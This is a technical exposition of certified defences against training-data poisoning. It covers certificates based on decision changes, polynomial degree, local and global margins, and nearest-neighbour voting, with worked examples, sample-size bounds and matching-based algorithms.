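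In October 2026, *Barely Monotone (min, +)-Convolution in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Hajiaghayi, Mittal and Seddighin, 2026) still cited n^1.5 as the bound for monotone sequences. It also cited a refinement by Bringmann, Dürr and Polak that takes about n√(M+1) steps when no entry exceeds M. Here M is a number of changes, which can be far smaller than the budget. With budgets up to 10,000 and at most 24 changes on each side, the direct method takes on the order of 100 million steps, the n^1.5 method a million and the refinement 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With so few changes, the learner can use an even simpler method and store the fewest mistakes needed for each number of changes on each side, which leaves only 25 × 25 = 625 sums per label, whatever the budget.

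### How much clean data a certificate needs

Blum and Saless also prove how many clean examples are enough for most new inputs to receive a certificate. Suppose the m clean examples are independent draws from a continuous distribution, and the target function has c changes. On each side of every change, before the next one, there must be a probability of at least ε/2c. If

m ≥ (2c/ε) × (2(b+1) + 8 ln(2c/δ)),

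then with probability at least 1 − δ over the clean sample, the region certified at level c contains at least 1 − ε of the distribution, whichever b examples an attacker adds.

The proof works as follows:

1. Mark off an interval of probability ε/2c on each side of every change. The 2c intervals have a total probability of at most ε.
2. Suppose each interval contains at least b+1 clean examples. A classifier with at most b mistakes must label at least one example in each interval correctly. The correct examples on the two sides of a true change have different labels, so the classifier must also change somewhere between them.
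3. This accounts for c changes. A classifier of complexity at most c has none left, so it agrees with the target function everywhere outside the intervals. All points there belong to the agreement region and keep their certificates.
4. The expected number of examples in an interval is μ = mε/2c. By a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its mean, the probability that an interval contains μ/2 examples or fewer is at most e^(−μ/8). If μ is at least 2(b+1), any interval with b or fewer examples falls under this bound. If μ is also at least 8 ln(2c/δ), the probability is at most δ/2c for each interval, and so at most δ for all 2c intervals together.

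The formula adds the two requirements on μ, although the larger one alone would be enough.

For a rule with four changes and ε = δ = 0.05, a budget of 10 requires about 10,000 clean examples and a budget of 100 about 39,000. If the attacker can replace examples, we must consider rivals with up to 2b mistakes on the clean set, which raises the requirement for a budget of 100 to about 71,000.

These numbers are somewhat pessimistic. If every stretch between changes contains more than b clean examples, the same reasoning shows that a point is uncertified if and only if at most b clean examples lie between it and a true change, because a rival can then move the change past the point within the budget. With four changes, this affects about 8(b+1) of the m gaps between neighbouring examples, or roughly 0.9% of new inputs in the first case and 2.1% in the second, well below the 5% that the theorem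 allows. Even so, the tolerated poisoning is a small share of the data. For large budgets, the bound on that share approaches ε/4c, or about 0.3% in this example.

### Two changes to spare

The theorem sets the complexity level at c, the exact complexity of the true rule. A user can allow for somewhat more complicated rules, but only up to a fixed limit. If no training example has exactly the test point's value, switching the label of the simplest classifier within the budget at that point alone leaves its mistakes unchanged and adds at most two decision changes, so c_high is at most c_low + 2. In the fifteen-point example, the difference is 2 for budgets 0 to 4 and then shrinks.

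Suppose the true rule has four changes and the provider has plenty of data. At level 4, almost every new email gets a certificate. At level 5, the provider loses the certificates at the two ends of the range, where a rival rule can use one extra change to relabel the last few examples. At level 6, it loses the certificate for every email whose length does not occur in the training data, because the true rule with an exception at that length has six changes and fits the data just as well. More data cannot fix this, so the provider can rely on these certificates only if it knows the number of changes in the true rule almost exactly.

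The experiments of Kearns and colleagues suggest that the true number of changes is hard to determine from data. They drew 2,000 examples from a rule that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 segments with alternating labels, and flipped each label with probability 0.2. Training error keeps falling as one allows more changes, so it can't be used to find the true number. Even the number of changes that minimized true error, which a learner cannot observe, was only close to the correct value. They compared three established methods for choosing the complexity from data, and none was best in every case. Their data are also too noisy for certificates. About 400 labels are wrong, but each segment contains only about 20 examples, so a rule that gives one entire segment the opposite label adds at most about 20 mistakes and is simpler than the true rule.

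The limit is less strict when many examples share the same value, as with the number of links in an email. An exception at a value shared by more than b clean reports exceeds the budget. A provider could round its inputs to create such ties, but the true rule would then have to give the same answer for all inputs that round to the same value.

### Polynomial degree

Most classifiers take more than one feature as input. For these, Blum and Saless consider the degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the label. Degree 1 gives linear separators, and degree 2 adds boundaries such as ellipses.

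A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d real roots, so its sign changes at most d times. For a finite dataset, the minimum degree equals the minimum number of changes, because we can place one root in each gap where the label must switch and multiply the corresponding factors. In one dimension, polynomial degree therefore gives the same certificates as the number of changes, and the dynamic programme can compute them.

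The limit of two also holds in higher dimensions. If a polynomial p fits the data within the budget and x₀ is the test point, we can multiply p by ‖x − x₀‖² − r², where r is small enough that no training example lies within distance r of x₀. This changes the sign of p at x₀ but not at any training example, and it raises the degree by only two. A user of this measure therefore also has to know the true degree almost exactly.

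The computation becomes much harder because the points no longer have an order for a dynamic programme to use. Blum and Saless therefore use the complexity-minimisation oracle from the previous section, which the learner must call again for every test point. For measures that depend on the test point, their oracle returns only a complexity value for each label, since the full classifier can be very complicated and the learner does not need it.

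With a budget of 0, an ordinary algorithm can replace the oracle. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues explain in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2010) that linear programming finds a perfect fit of any fixed degree in polynomial time if one exists. Each coefficient is a variable in the linear program, so fitting a polynomial of degree 3 in 20 features takes 1,771 variables. If the learner may make mistakes, it also has to decide which examples to ignore, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000.

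No shortcut works for all datasets unless P = NP. Earlier work showed that finding a linear separator that labels slightly more than half of the examples correctly is NP-hard, even if some linear separator labels almost all of them correctly. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the problem stays NP-hard even if the algorithm may return a polynomial of degree 2. Some constant classifier always labels at least half of the examples correctly, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can do barely better than ignoring the inputs. The oracle would solve this problem, because with a suitable budget it would return a classifier of degree at most 1 that labels almost everything correctly. These results concern worst-case data with many features, and do not rule out methods that work with few features or very small budgets.

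### Penalising rare regions

Counting changes gives an exception for a single email the same weight as one that covers a third of all mail. The interval probability mass distinguishes them by giving an interval that holds k of the n training examples a score of n/(k+1). Blum and Saless use this formula in their algorithm, but they also write the score as 1/(k/n + 1), which is not equal to it. For 33 examples out of 100, the first formula gives 2.9 and the second gives 0.75. The second would hardly penalise rarity, because its value always lies between 0.5 and 1.

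Consider 1,000 correctly labelled examples in five intervals of 200, with a test point in the middle of one interval and a budget of 10. The simplest rival rule switches the label at the test point and at the 10 examples nearest to it. Counting changes gives a complexity of 4 for the original five intervals and 6 for the rival. Under the interval probability mass, the original intervals have a total complexity of about 25. The rival's total is about 132, of which the small new interval contributes 1000/11, or about 91. The provider no longer needs to know the true rule's complexity almost exactly, since any value below 132 will do. In practice, it has to believe that no region of the true rule contains as little as about 1% of the examples.

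Blum and Saless's algorithm for this measure handles only attackers who flip labels. These attackers leave the inputs in place, so the learner can read the counts directly from the observed set. The dynamic programme must also track how many examples the current interval contains, because starting a new interval adds n/2, while extending one from k−1 to k examples changes its score from n/k to n/(k+1).

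The extra dimension makes the tables up to n times larger. Test-time prediction is also slower, because if the test point joins an interval that extends to both sides, the score depends on the combined count, and the learner cannot just add a left score and a right score. For each split of the budget, it also has to try combinations of left and right lengths, and there can be on the order of n² of them.

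### Order without distance

Both the number of changes and the interval probability mass require inputs that can be put in order. If emails have several features, a provider could sort them by only one, but would lose the information in the others. It could also sort them by a score learned from the data, but an attacker might then poison the score.

Neither measure depends on the distances between inputs. Replacing every email's length with its logarithm would leave all the certificates unchanged, which is convenient when no scale is obviously right. The drawback is that the learner treats close and remote neighbours alike. Suppose every training email of up to 2,000 characters is spam, every one from 9,000 to 20,000 characters is legitimate, and there are none in between. At a budget of 0, the learner abstains on an email of 2,001 characters, because the single change could come before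 or after it. It certifies an email of 900,000 characters as legitimate, although no training email is close to that long.

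## Distance from the test point to the decision boundary

In the last example, a learner that counts decision changes abstained on an email of 2,001 characters and certified one of 900,000. The local margin takes distance into account. In symbols, the margin of a classifier h at a test point x is the distance to the nearest point that h labels differently:

r(h, x) = inf { d(x, x′) : h(x′) ≠ h(x) },

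where d is a distance the user chooses. The complexity is 1/r. The margin that matters for a certificate is that of the unknown target function, not that of a trained model.

Suppose the longest spam email in the training data has 2,000 characters and the legitimate ones have between 9,000 and 20,000. At a budget of 0, a rule that labels the 2,001-character email legitimate has a margin of at most 1 character, while a rule that labels it spam can have a margin of 6,999. The learner therefore returns "spam", and the provider can rely on this label if the true boundary is more than 1 character away. The learner labels the 900,000-character email "legitimate", but this label is guaranteed only if the true boundary is more than 880,000 characters away, which few providers would assume.

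### A formula for the complexity of a label

Let D_y be the distance from x to the (b+1)st nearest training example whose label is not y. Blum and Saless show that the lowest complexity of any classifier that labels x as y and makes at most b mistakes on the observed set is 1/D_y.

A classifier that makes at most b mistakes cannot have a margin larger than D_y. It must agree with the observed label of at least one of the b+1 nearest examples with a label other than y, so it gives some point within distance D_y a label other than y.

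A classifier can also achieve a margin of D_y. It labels every point in the open ball of radius D_y around x as y, gives each training example outside the ball its observed label, and labels everything else y. It makes mistakes only on training examples inside the ball with a label other than y, and there are at most b of those. If the whole training set has at most b examples with a label other than y, the classifier that labels everything y is within the budget, and the complexity is 0.

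The construction assumes that no input has two different labels in the data. If one does, every classifier makes at least one mistake on that input, which can leave less of the budget for the ball. The formula may then give too low a value for c_high, so the certificate is still correct but more cautious than necessary.

With two labels, the certificate means that y is the correct label for x if at most b training examples are corrupt and the true boundary is farther from x than the (b+1)st nearest example labelled y. At least one of the b+1 nearest examples labelled y must have its true label. That example is closer to x than any point whose true label differs from that of x, so the true label of x is also y.

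As with the other measures, only false labels count against the budget, so an attacker cannot cause a false certificate by adding correctly labelled examples (a clean-label attack).

The b+1 examples can also serve as an explanation for the user. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a subset of the training data such that every classifier in the class that makes at most b mistakes on the subset gives the test point the same label. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the paper's example, d+1 examples can be enough at a budget of 0. Under an assumed local margin, b+1 examples with the same label are enough in any number of dimensions, provided they all lie closer to x than that margin. No smaller set works, because a classifier that gives every point the opposite label makes at most b mistakes on it. To justify a spam label at a budget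 of 10, the provider could show the user 11 similar messages labeled spam.

### Any number of labels

The algorithm needs no training:

1. Compute the distance from x to every training example.
2. For each label y, find D_y.
3. Return the label with the largest D_y. Its complexity 1/D_y is c_low, and c_high is 1 over the second-largest value. If the two largest values are equal, abstain.

With 10,000 training examples and 20 features, the first step computes 200,000 coordinate differences for each test point. The method for decision changes is faster at test time only because it prepares its tables in advance. Once the learner has sorted the distances, it can read off the result for every budget b, since D_y is the (b+1)st entry in a sorted list.

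Blum and Saless give a two-label example whose results imply 18 positive and 18 negative training points. One point of each label is at distance 1/3 from the test point, six positive points are at distance 1, eleven negative points are at distance 2, five points of each label are at distance 3, and six positive points and one negative point are at distance 4.

| Budget | Distance to the (b+1)st negative example | Distance to the (b+1)st positive example | Output |
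|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | abstain |
| 1 to 6 | 2 | 1 | +, [1/2, 1) |
| 7 to 11 | 2 | 3 | −, [1/3, 1/2) |
| 12 to 16 | 3 | 4 | −, [1/4, 1/3) |
| 17 | 4 | 4 | abstain |
| 18 or more | none | none | abstain |

The certified label is "+" at a budget of 1 if the true boundary is more than 1 unit away, and "−" at a budget of 7 if the boundary is more than 2 units away. These certificates do not conflict, because if the boundary were more than 2 units away, at least 7 of the 19 points within 2 units would be corrupt.

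With three or more labels, a prediction can be certified with fewer than b+1 examples in its favour. Suppose the budget b is 2 and the four nearest emails are labelled, in order, spam, spam, personal and work. If the true boundary is farther away than all four, they share one true label. If that label were "personal" or "work", three of the observed labels would be false. Only "spam" is within the budget, although just two emails have that label.

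### A vote among 2b+1 neighbours

With two labels and no ties in distance, the local-margin learner gives the same prediction as the k-nearest-neighbour rule with k = 2b+1, which predicts the majority label among the k training examples closest to the test point. Blum and Saless do not state this, but it follows from their formula. Among the 2b+1 nearest examples, one label appears at least b+1 times and the other at most b times. The (b+1)st nearest example of the majority label is therefore among them, and the (b+1)st nearest example of the minority label is farther away. The learner predicts the label whose (b+1)st nearest example is closer, which is the majority label.

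The budget thus sets how many neighbours vote. A provider that allows for 10 corrupt reports consults 21, and the certificate also includes how far the test point must be from the true boundary for their vote to be right.

A similar count shows which test points keep a valid certificate under every attack. Let r be the true margin at x. If the attacker can only add examples, x keeps a certificate whose assumption is true exactly when at least b+1 clean examples lie closer to x than r. These examples all have the true label of x, and the attacker cannot remove them. If the attacker can replace examples, at least 2b+1 such examples are needed, so that b+1 remain after b are replaced.

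### Stability of the same vote

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, derive a stability certificate for nearest-neighbour voting. Let s₁ and s₂ be the numbers of votes for the two leading labels. A poisoned example can at worst take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, whether the attacker modifies, adds or removes it. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

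⌈(s₁ − s₂ + t)/2⌉ − 1,

where t is 1 if the rule for breaking ties favours the leader and 0 otherwise. This is about half the gap in votes.

With two labels and 2b+1 voters, the formula gives a tolerance of b only if the vote is unanimous. The correctness certificate needs only a majority of one, but it requires an assumption about the true boundary. Suppose 21 clean spam reports lie within 0.4 of a new message whose true margin is 0.5. An attacker relabels 10 of them. The vote is now 11 to 10, so the stability certificate tolerates no further corruption. The correctness certificate at a budget of 10 still holds, because the eleventh spam report is at most 0.4 away, which is less than the margin of 0.5.

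A stability certificate can also be valid when the predicted label is wrong. If the new message is a rare legitimate one in a tiny region among 21 spam reports, the vote for spam is unanimous and the certificate is valid at a budget of 10. The correctness certificate would also give the wrong label, but its assumption would be false, since the boundary of the region is closer than the eleventh report.

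Jia and colleagues tested their certificates on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They measured certified accuracy, a lower bound on the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under any attack within the budget. With 1,000 poisoned examples, voting among all neighbours within a fixed radius had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging, which trains many classifiers on random subsamples, and 40.8% higher than a method that trains them on separate partitions. A poisoned example can corrupt several voters in those methods but only one in neighbour voting. Certifying a single image against 1,000 poisoned examples requires a lead of about 2,000 votes, and their k-nearest-neighbour version used 5,000 voters by default. Using more voters increased robustness but reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

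Some of the improvement came from certifying several images together. An attacker who removes a neighbour labelled "3" weakens the vote for "3" but not the vote for "7" on another image, so the attacker's budget may be too small to change both predictions. Joint certification raised certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned examples.

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) showed that these certificates are unsound if the user tunes the number of voters, k, on the poisoned data. A fake example far from the test point can then change the prediction by changing k, for instance from 3 to 5. The paper's method covers the tuning step and searches for a set of suspect examples whose removal would change the prediction. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with up to 150 poisoned examples, it settled every test case, while Jia and colleagues' method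 settled 10%. In the local-margin learner, the budget fixes the number of voters, so the learner avoids the tuning problem as long as the user does not tune the budget on the data.

More recent work applies such certificates to features from large pretrained models, often with very few labelled examples. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, used features from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. In each task, the classifier had to distinguish five classes using ten labelled images per class. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a dataset for such tasks. *FCert* (2024) compares the test image's average distance to each class after discarding the most extreme distances. LeFCert, Lai and colleagues' method, also uses text descriptions of the classes.

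| Method | No poisoning | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 test images, so small differences mean little. The percentage for voting drops to zero because a class has only ten examples, and five replacements can turn even a 10–0 vote into a tie. Plain voting is also no longer the strongest method on such features. All three methods certify only that a prediction is stable. The researchers know that the certified predictions are correct because they have the true labels of the test images, which a provider would not have for a new message.

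### What the user has to believe

A user who counts decision changes has to know the true number almost exactly, but one who uses the local margin may need only a much rougher estimate. Consider again the new message among 500 nearly identical ones that users have reported as spam. Suppose those are all within 0.01 of it, and the nearest message reported as legitimate is 0.8 away. At a budget of 10, the label "spam" is guaranteed for any true margin above 0.01. The contrived rule that makes an exception for the new message has a margin below 0.01, so its complexity there is over 100.

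However, the belief cannot hold for every message, because any rule that uses both labels on a continuous range of inputs has points arbitrarily close to its boundary. Suppose the provider trusts every certificate that requires a margin of at most ρ. If the budget is large enough, a trusted label can be wrong only when the message lies within ρ of the true boundary. If 2% of incoming mail lies that close, the provider trusts a wrong label for at most 2% of messages.

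That average is less reassuring against a targeted attack, since the attacker can pick a message near the boundary. The classifier may mislabel some of these messages even without poisoning. The provider therefore needs a reason to think the particular message is far from the boundary. As with any complexity measure, the provider cannot get that reason from the training data.

### The cost of dimension

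Blum and Saless work out how much clean data is enough only for the number of decision changes. Their argument can be adapted to the local margin. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate. Divide this unit cube into N = (1/ρ)^d cells of side ρ, choosing ρ so that 1/ρ is a whole number. Let the m clean examples be independent draws from any distribution on the cube. If

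m ≥ (N/ε) × (2(b+1) + 8 ln(N/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, all points with a true margin above ρ keep a valid certificate whichever b examples an attacker adds, except for a set of probability at most ε.

The proof has three steps:

1. Ignore all cells with a probability below ε/N. There are at most N of them, so their total probability is at most ε.
2. Each remaining cell contains at least 2(b+1) + 8 ln(N/δ) clean examples on average. By the same Chernoff bound as before, the probability that a given cell contains b or fewer is at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining cell therefore contains at least b+1.
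3. Take a point x in one of these cells with a true margin above ρ. The clean examples in its cell are at most ρ away, so they all have the true label of x. There are at least b+1 of them closer than the true boundary, which is the condition for x to keep its certificate.

If the attacker can replace examples, each cell needs 2b+1 clean examples, so 2b+1 takes the place of b+1 in the formula.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. The table uses ρ = 0.1, a budget of 10 and ε = δ = 0.05. For comparison, the last column shows 11/(0.2)^d, the number of uniformly distributed examples needed for a point well inside the cube to have, on average, 11 of them within 0.1.

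| Dimension | Cells | Examples that are enough | Examples for 11 neighbours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13,000 | 55 |
| 2 | 100 | 166,000 | 275 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 280 million | 34,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 5 × 10¹³ | 110 million |

The bound is very loose for uniform data, partly because it has to cover every distribution and counts only neighbours in the same cell. But the last column also grows fivefold with each added dimension, so the exponential growth is real for uniform data and not a weakness of the proof. With ordinary Euclidean distance the bound is worse, because two points in the same cell can be ρ√d apart. In ten dimensions, keeping them within 0.1 of each other takes about 100,000 times as many cells.

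The true margins may also shrink as the dimension grows. Suppose a rule flags an input if the average of its coordinates exceeds 1/2. Shifting every coordinate slightly in the same direction can move an input across the boundary, so the margin is roughly the difference between the average and 1/2. For uniform data, 80% of inputs have a margin above 0.1 in one dimension, but less than a third do in ten dimensions and less than 1% in a hundred. Even with unlimited data, few points could be certified at that margin in high dimensions.

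Real data may be far from uniform. If all inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface within the cube, only the cells that the surface passes through matter for the proof. For a curved sheet that passes through 300 cells, about 550,000 examples are enough, whether the inputs have 10 coordinates or 768. The learner does not need a description of the surface, because it uses only distances between examples. It also makes sense to define the margin as the distance to the nearest input that can occur and has a different label. Otherwise the margin assumption would also restrict how the true rule labels inputs that cannot occur.

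A provider does not need to estimate the dimension in advance. The learner outputs the margin each prediction requires, so the provider can check on a sample of messages whether their neighbours are close enough to be useful.

### Choosing the distance

The local margin depends on the scale of the inputs, unlike the number of decision changes. Suppose a new email has 12 links and 1,000 characters. One training email, labeled spam, has 12 links and 1,400 characters, and another, labeled legitimate, has no links and 1,005 characters. If a link counts as much as a character, the Euclidean distances are 400 and 13, and at a budget of 0 the learner returns "legitimate". If a link counts as much as 100 characters, the distances are 400 and about 1,200, and it returns "spam". Both certificates are formally valid, but the first requires a true margin above 13 on the first scale and the second requires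 a true margin above 400 on the second scale. At most one of these conditions can be true.

For images and text, distances between raw coordinates such as pixel values often measure similarity poorly, so practitioners measure distances between features computed by a neural network. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples, Jia and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of nearest-neighbour voting by 43% by switching to CLIP features. This required assuming that nobody had poisoned CLIP, and they left pretrained features out of their main comparison because of the risk that someone had.

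Features learned from the poisoned training set are more doubtful. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves the images unchanged. For each image, they computed the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, as a sign that its own label might be false. They scored this check by how often it ranks a falsely labelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In an attack that makes the model mistake dogs for cats, the score was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without these labels, and 0.995 with the same network trained on clean labels instead. The low score therefore came from training on false labels, rather than from training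 on labels in general. The network had fitted the false labels, which moved the corrupted images towards the class the attacker had chosen.

These experiments measured how well one can detect false labels. They did not test certificates, but they are relevant to choosing a distance. The proof for the local margin works with any distance, even one computed from poisoned data, because it relies only on the number of false labels. However, poisoned data can make beliefs about the true boundary less reliable. An attacker who influences the features might move a dog into a dense group of cats. The learner would then certify "cat" on the assumption of a very small true margin, and that assumption would look safe to a user who does not know that the features are corrupt.

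## The smallest margin over the whole training set

A certificate based on the local margin assumes that the true boundary is far from the test point. It assumes nothing about the rest of the boundary, which may pass arbitrarily close to the training examples. The global margin covers them too. It is the smallest local margin over a set T that contains the clean examples and the test point:

r(h, T) = min { r(h, z) : z ∈ T }.

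The complexity is again 1/r. This measure suits a user who believes that a clear gap separates spam from legitimate mail everywhere, not only around one message. As with other measures that depend on the training data, the learner may leave out up to b observed examples, choosing those whose removal gives the largest margin.

### Half the distance between the closest opposite pair

Let D be the distance between the closest two points in T with different labels. Blum and Saless show that the largest margin any classifier can achieve with these labels is D/2, so the lowest complexity is 2/D.

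No classifier can do better, because it must label the midpoint of the closest pair, which is D/2 from both points. That label differs from the label of at least one of them.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest point in T, achieves D/2. Suppose an input is less than D/2 from a point z in T. Every point in T with a different label from z is at least D from z, so by the triangle inequality it is more than D/2 from the input. The point in T closest to the input therefore has the same label as z, and the classifier gives the input that label.

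Blum and Saless state this result for every metric space, meaning any set of inputs with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. However, their proof uses a point between the closest pair, and some spaces have no such point. Suppose the only inputs are A and B, at distance 1. The training set contains A with the label "+", the test point is B, and the budget is 0. The formula gives "−" a complexity of 2, so the learner certifies "+" for any true rule of complexity below 2. But the rule that labels A "+" and B "−" has a margin of 1, the distance between A and B, so its complexity is 1 and the certificate is false.

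Real inputs can have the same problem. No whole number of links lies between 3 and 4, and no string lies between "free" and "fr3e" if distance is the number of single-character edits. The midpoint of two images in feature space may not correspond to any possible image. In such cases the learner can report 1/D as c_high instead of 2/D. This is safe in every metric space, because the two points of the closest pair have different labels and are at distance D from each other.

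An older definition of the margin avoids the problem. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) extend support vector machines, which separate two classes by a flat boundary with the largest possible margin, to data that have distances but no coordinates. They classify an input by the sign of a function f that is at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. Among such functions, they look for the one with the smallest Lipschitz constant L, the most f can change per unit of distance, and they define the margin as 1/L.

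Between the two points of the closest opposite pair, f has to change by at least 2 over a distance of D, so L is at least 2/D. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that the function

g(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative example − distance from x to the nearest positive example) / D

achieves this value. Its sign is the nearest-neighbour prediction, so they conclude that the nearest-neighbour classifier is a large-margin classifier. The 2 in their formula comes from the gap between the labels 1 and −1, and it needs no midpoint.

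This suggests a simpler way to state what the user must assume. If c_high is 2/D′, the certificate holds as long as at most b examples are corrupt and, among the clean examples and the test point, any two points with different true labels are more than D′ apart. This assumption concerns only the true labels of these points. It is also weaker than an assumption about the true boundary, which might pass very close to an example even if the nearest example on the other side is far away.

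### Four training points

Suppose there are positive examples at 0 and 2 on a line, negative examples at 3 and 8, and a test point at 4. The table shows the distance between the closest two points with opposite labels, for each possible label of the test point and each example the learner could leave out.

| Example left out | Closest pair if the test point is + | Closest pair if the test point is − |
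|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| + at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| + at 2 | 1 | 3 |
| − at 3 | 4 | 2 |
| − at 8 | 1 | 1 |

At a budget of 0, both labels have complexity 2/1 = 2, because the examples at 2 and 3 are so close together that the test point's label doesn't change the complexity. The learner therefore abstains.

At a budget of 1, the best choice for "+" is to leave out the example at 3, which gives a complexity of 2/4 = 0.5. The best choice for "−" is to leave out the example at 2, which gives 2/3, or about 0.67. The learner returns "+" with levels 0.5 and 0.67. The label is correct if at most one example is corrupt and the true boundary is more than 1.5 units from every clean example and from the test point.

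This prediction contradicts the nearest training example, which is negative. Under the assumption, the examples at 2 and 3 cannot both be genuine, so one of them is corrupt, and the budget of 1 allows no others. If the test point were negative, the positive example at 2 would be too close to it and would have to be the corrupt one. But then the positive example at 0 and the negative one at 3 would both be genuine and only 3 units apart, which the assumption rules out. A learner that uses the local margin cannot apply this argument, and it abstains because, at a budget of 1, the second-nearest example of each label is 4 units away.

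### From conflicts to matchings

One can try every deletion with four examples, but this soon becomes impossible as the dataset and the budget grow. Blum and Saless avoid this search by fixing a margin r and asking how many examples the learner has to delete to achieve that margin.

They draw a graph with one vertex for each training example and an edge between any two examples that have different labels and are closer than 2r. A classifier with margin r cannot give both examples on an edge their observed labels, so the learner has to delete a set of examples that includes at least one end of every edge. Such a set is called a vertex cover, so the minimum number of deletions is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

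Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard in general. With two labels, however, the graph is bipartite because every edge joins a positive example to a negative one. By Kőnig's theorem, the smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph has the same size as the largest matching, a set of edges that share no vertices. If the largest matching contains seven conflicts, at least seven deletions are needed because the conflicts share no examples, and the theorem guarantees that seven are enough. Efficient algorithms exist for finding the largest matching.

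The test point cannot be deleted. If it has the label y, the learner must delete every example within 2r of it that has the other label. The full method is as follows:

1. At training time, compute the distances between all oppositely labelled examples and sort them.
2. Add the edges in order of distance and update the largest matching after each one. Stop when the matching has more than b edges, since no larger margin fits the budget.
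3. When a test point arrives, choose a label y and a candidate distance D = 2r. Count the examples closer than D to the test point that have the other label. Call this number k. If k exceeds b, D is too large.
4. Otherwise delete those k examples and find the largest matching among the rest. If it has at most b − k edges, D is achievable.
5. Use binary search to find the largest achievable D. The complexity of y is 2/D, or 0 if the learner can delete every example with the other label.
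6. Repeat for the other label. Return the label with the lower complexity, or abstain if they are equal.

Binary search works because a larger D only adds conflicts. In the example with four points and a budget of 1, the learner can achieve a distance of 4 for "+" by deleting only the example at 3. For "−", a distance of 4 requires deleting the example at 2 and one of the pair at 0 and 3, which exceeds the budget.

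The candidate distances in the last two steps must include those from the test point to the training examples. The pseudocode in the 2025 version of Blum and Saless's paper searches only the distances between training examples, which here are 1, 3, 6 and 8. It therefore misses the distance 4, finds the same complexity for both labels and abstains.

### What a query costs

For n training examples, the sorting takes on the order of n² log n steps. Each new edge can enlarge the largest matching by at most one edge, and a single search is enough to check whether it does. The search looks for an augmenting path, which starts and ends at unmatched vertices and alternates between edges outside and inside the matching. Swapping the two kinds of edge along the path gives a matching with one more edge. If the graph has E edges when the learner stops, the searches and swaps together take at most on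 the order of E² steps.

At test time, the learner can reuse the stored matching. Blum and Saless add k copies of the test point to the graph and connect each copy to one of the k examples that the learner has to delete. Each copy has only one edge, so a smallest cover can always contain the example instead of the copy. Updating the matching then requires at most k augmenting paths, each of which takes on the order of E + k steps. If k is close to b, it is faster to remove the k examples and search for a matching among the rest, because the learner can stop as soon as it finds more than b − k edges. Blum and Saless also mention recomputing the matching from scratch, in time almost proportional to the number of edges, and using a dynamic matching algorithm that suits dense graphs.

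Suppose there are 5,000 examples of each label and a budget of 10. At training time, the learner computes 25 million distances. Each graph it needs at test time has at most 50,000 edges, because ten examples cover all the edges and each example has at most 5,000. In the worst case, a query takes 10 augmenting paths for each of about 16 candidate distances and for both labels, or about 16 million steps. The method for decision changes takes a few dozen steps at test time. Querying the global margin takes the most computation of the three measures, although it still avoids retraining.

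Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer used the conflict graph in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013), before it was used in certificates. Building on von Luxburg and Bousquet's work, they looked for a classifier that trades some mistakes for a smaller Lipschitz constant L. For each L, they connect examples with opposite labels that are closer than 2/L and use Kőnig's theorem to find the fewest possible mistakes. Checking every relevant L exactly takes on the order of n^4.373 steps. For data of low intrinsic dimension, they reduce this to nearly linear time by accepting an error bound slightly more than twice the best one.

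Gottlieb and colleagues use the graph for structural risk minimisation, so their guarantee concerns the average error on random data. If a classifier with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

(2/n) × (V log₂(34en/V) log₂(578n) + log₂(4/δ)), with V = (16 L × diameter)^dimension.

The diameter is the largest distance between two inputs. The dimension is the doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball. For inputs between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 18%. This is a weak guarantee for so much data, but it does not require the true rule to have a large margin.

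### Three or more labels

With three labels, the graph may no longer be bipartite. Suppose three emails, one labelled spam, one personal and one work, are all close to one another. Any two of the three conflicts share an email, so the largest matching has one edge. But the learner has to delete two emails to remove all the conflicts.

Blum and Saless prove that an optimal learner for the global margin is NP-hard to implement for three or more labels. They start from a problem already known to be hard, finding the smallest vertex cover in a graph where every vertex has exactly three edges, and turn any such graph into a training set:

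1. Colour the vertices with three colours so that connected vertices have different colours. Apart from one trivial case, this is always possible for these graphs, and an efficient algorithm can do it. The colours become the labels.
2. Represent each vertex by a list of numbers with one entry per edge of the graph. The entry is 1 if the edge touches the vertex and 0 otherwise, so every list contains exactly three 1s.
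3. Two connected vertices share one edge, so their lists differ in four places and their Euclidean distance is √4 = 2. Two unconnected vertices share none, so their lists differ in six places and their distance is √6, or about 2.45.

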